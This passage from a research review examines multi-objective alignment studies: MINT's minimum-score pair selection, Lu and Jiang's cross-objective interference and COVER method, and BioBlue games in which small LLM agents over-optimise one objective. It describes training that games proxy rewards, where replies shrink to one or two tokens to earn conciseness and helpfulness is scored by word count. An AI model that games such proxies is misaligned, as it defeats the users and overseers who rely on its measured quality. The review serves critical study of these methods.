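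Both scores rose a lot, which suggests that using the minimum may not be the main reason for the improvement. Training on the best of eight replies would probably improve a model under any sensible way of picking the best, and Tu and colleagues report no model trained on pairs chosen by the sum. The rejected reply is the one with the lowest minimum, although they describe it as the most lopsided of the eight. A reply that scored 0.1 on both objectives would be rejected before one that scored 0.2 and 0.9, even though the first is perfectly balanced. Many of the pairs may therefore have taught the model only to prefer good replies to bad ones.

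The same judge, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, selected the training pairs and graded the results. The gains are evidence that training moved the model's behaviour towards replies that this judge scores highly, but they don't show whether a distressed person would find the replies more helpful. The judge also gave low scores to the people in the original conversations. In haggling, their turns averaged 0.28 on price and 0.47 on warmth, well below both versions of the model. Tu and colleagues present the emotional-support model as more balanced than human experts, but scores like these may mean only that people write in ways the scoring instructions don't account for.

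Longer conversations reduced the advantage. Tu and colleagues had the models talk to simulated partners and averaged the lower score over all turns up to a given point. In emotional support, MINT led the version its training started from by 0.24 on the first turn and by 0.15 over ten turns. But that version had already learned to imitate the human supporters, which seems to have harmed it in long conversations. The original Llama model, without either kind of training, averaged 0.32 over the whole conversation, slightly more than MINT's 0.29.

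In haggling, MINT beat the original model by 0.08 on the first turn but by only 0.001 over eight turns. Since the second figure includes the first turn, MINT must have done slightly worse in the later turns. Tu and colleagues conclude that selecting by the minimum helps only as long as the starting model is out of balance. Their results also fit the simpler explanation that a poor model has more to gain from training than a good one.

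### When one objective improves at another's expense

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, compared nine existing ways of combining objectives and one of their own. They looked for cases during training in which one objective fell well below its peak while another kept improving, which they call cross-objective interference.

The main test used mathematics problems and three rewards, each either 0 or 1. A response earned the first for a correct answer, the second for a clear step-by-step layout, and the third for being shorter than the average response so far. Interference occurred in 19 of 30 training runs, and accuracy was the objective it harmed each time. The next table shows the results for one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base. Tokens are the words and word fragments that make up a response.

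| Objectives in training | Final accuracy | Final length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.54 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.13 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.00 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.36 | 113 |

The conciseness reward is part of the problem. Responses have to be shorter than average to earn it, and the average falls as responses get shorter, so there is always an incentive to shorten them further. A reward for staying under a fixed length would probably have caused less trouble under any of the rules.

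Lu and Jiang also worked out when an objective will improve. After a small training step, the change in an objective is approximately the step size times the covariance between that objective's reward and the combined score, measured over the model's own responses. The objective therefore improves when responses with higher combined scores also tend to have higher rewards on that objective.

Suppose a model's responses to a problem are scored for accuracy, brevity and tidiness. Half are correct but long and untidy, scoring (1, 0, 0), and the other half are wrong but short and tidy, scoring (0, 1, 1). The totals are 1 and 2. The covariance between accuracy and the total is −0.25, so training on the sum makes wrong answers more common.

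Using each response's lowest score wouldn't help, because it is 0 for both kinds. SFELLA wouldn't help either, because when every score is 0 or 1, any increasing curve adds the same fixed amount for each 1, so the ranking is the same as under the plain sum. With rewards like these, a rule can favour the lowest-scoring objective only if it uses averages over many responses.

The smooth Tchebycheff rule, in the form Lu and Jiang used, does work this way. It gradually shifts weight towards the objectives that are furthest below their best values. On the mathematics problems it reached a final accuracy of 0.44 with the same small model, among the highest of the ten methods, though with much longer responses than most. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, it failed completely:

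| Rule | Helpfulness | Following instructions | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Smooth Tchebycheff | 0.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

The rule meant to protect the worst objective left helpfulness at zero, because the model's replies had shrunk to a single token. A one-token reply is useless by any standard. But the test measured helpfulness only by word count, with full marks for 150 words or more, so the scores don't show whether the weighted sum's replies were any good.

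The covariance result suggests why the rule couldn't recover. Once every reply is one token long, all replies are almost equally helpful, so the covariance is close to zero. The model then has no replies longer than one token to learn from, however much weight helpfulness gets.

Lu and Jiang therefore propose COVER, a method that raises an objective's weight when its covariance falls below a target, even if its score is still high. With a high target for accuracy, final accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 0.36 to 0.44, while conciseness fell from 0.96 to 0.86. With a lower target, the method did no better than a weighted sum.

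It also came too late in a test on summarizing news articles. Summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and the share of the reference summary they covered fell from about 0.24 to 0.05, even though the method raised the weight on coverage at every step, up to 68 per cent of the total. Giving priority to a failing objective seems to work only while the model still produces some responses that do well on it.

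The choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of rule. Of the 19 runs with interference, 18 involved two Qwen2.5 models. On the newer Qwen3-1.7B-Base, eight of the ten methods improved all three objectives together, one failed to learn, and only the weighted sum caused interference. Model size made little difference. In one comparison using the same training method, accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 0.67 to 0.51 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and rose from 0.31 to 0.80 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

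Accuracy is the closest thing these studies have to an independent standard, because whether an answer is right doesn't depend on the rule used to train the model. Adjusting the weights on the objectives during training can give better accuracy than keeping them fixed. The evidence for shifting weight towards the objective with the lowest score is mixed, since the smooth Tchebycheff rule did well on one test and very badly on another.

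### Whether models keep a balance themselves

Developers increasingly use language models as agents that make many decisions in a row, so how a finished model handles several objectives also matters. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026) tested this with simple text games. Roland Pihlakas is one of the three researchers who proposed the soft maximin principle. Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran most of the research at a hackathon in early 2025 on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024. Much more capable models have appeared since, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

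Each model played each game ten times, for 100 steps at a time. At every step it saw the whole history of the game and a separate reward for each objective, and it replied with one or two numbers. There were four games:

- Harvesting: the model takes potatoes from a stock that grows back faster when more remain.
- One need: the model eats to keep a bodily level close to a target while random changes push it up or down.
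- Two needs: the same, with two independent levels.
- Two stocks: the model divides up to 10 units per step between two stocks, and each further unit in a stock earns less.

Both models handled one need well. In the harvesting game, Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much and GPT-4o mini too little. In one run, GPT-4o mini let the stock reach its maximum of 20. It could then have harvested 5 at every step, but it kept cycling through harvests of 2, 3 and 4.

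When there were two needs, both models sometimes kept raising one level far beyond its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to their targets for about 40 steps, then let the second climb until it was 227 above its target of 100. In another, it ate 15 units, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount, with a few interruptions, until it was eating 325 at a time. The level ended almost 11,000 above its target.

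In one run with two stocks, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all 10 units into the first stock at every step from step 11 to the end, finishing with 1,076 in one and 154 in the other. Its harvest rewards totalled about 254, compared with 337 if it had finished with equal stocks. The game also subtracted a penalty for imbalance, which came to more than 21,000 points over those 90 steps.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report overall failure rates. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain in a post about the project, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, that averages would hide the patterns, because failures start at different steps and can favour either objective. This is a good reason to publish individual runs, which they did, but they could also have counted the failed runs. Some runs went well to the end, and readers can't tell from the published examples alone how typical the dramatic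 ones are.

Pihlakas and colleagues suspect that developers' habit of summing rewards during training is part of the cause, since a plain sum often makes it best to pursue one objective and neglect the rest. They suggest training with concave functions instead but haven't tested this.

The games give some reason for doubt, because the models did badly by the plain sum of the rewards as well as by any rule that favours the lowest objective. When GPT-4o mini ate 325 units, it earned 325 points for eating and lost about 110,000 for being so far above the target. A model that added up the rewards it was shown would have stopped eating long before. It would also have acted differently with the two stocks, where near the end of the run another 10 units would have earned 0.9 points in the first stock and 6.3 in the second, even before the penalty for imbalance.

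Another of their explanations is that the models copied their own recent behaviour. A language model learns to continue patterns, so after 15, 20, 25 it is likely to produce 30. The results improved when the instructions included a sentence recommending that the stocks be balanced. Even so, in one run GPT-4o mini's first five moves for one stock were 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and from step 6 onwards it still put everything into that stock.

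Researchers could tell these explanations apart by showing the model only the current state of the game, since none of the games requires the history. If the drift disappeared, the cause would be pattern-copying, and a concave rule in training might do little to prevent it.
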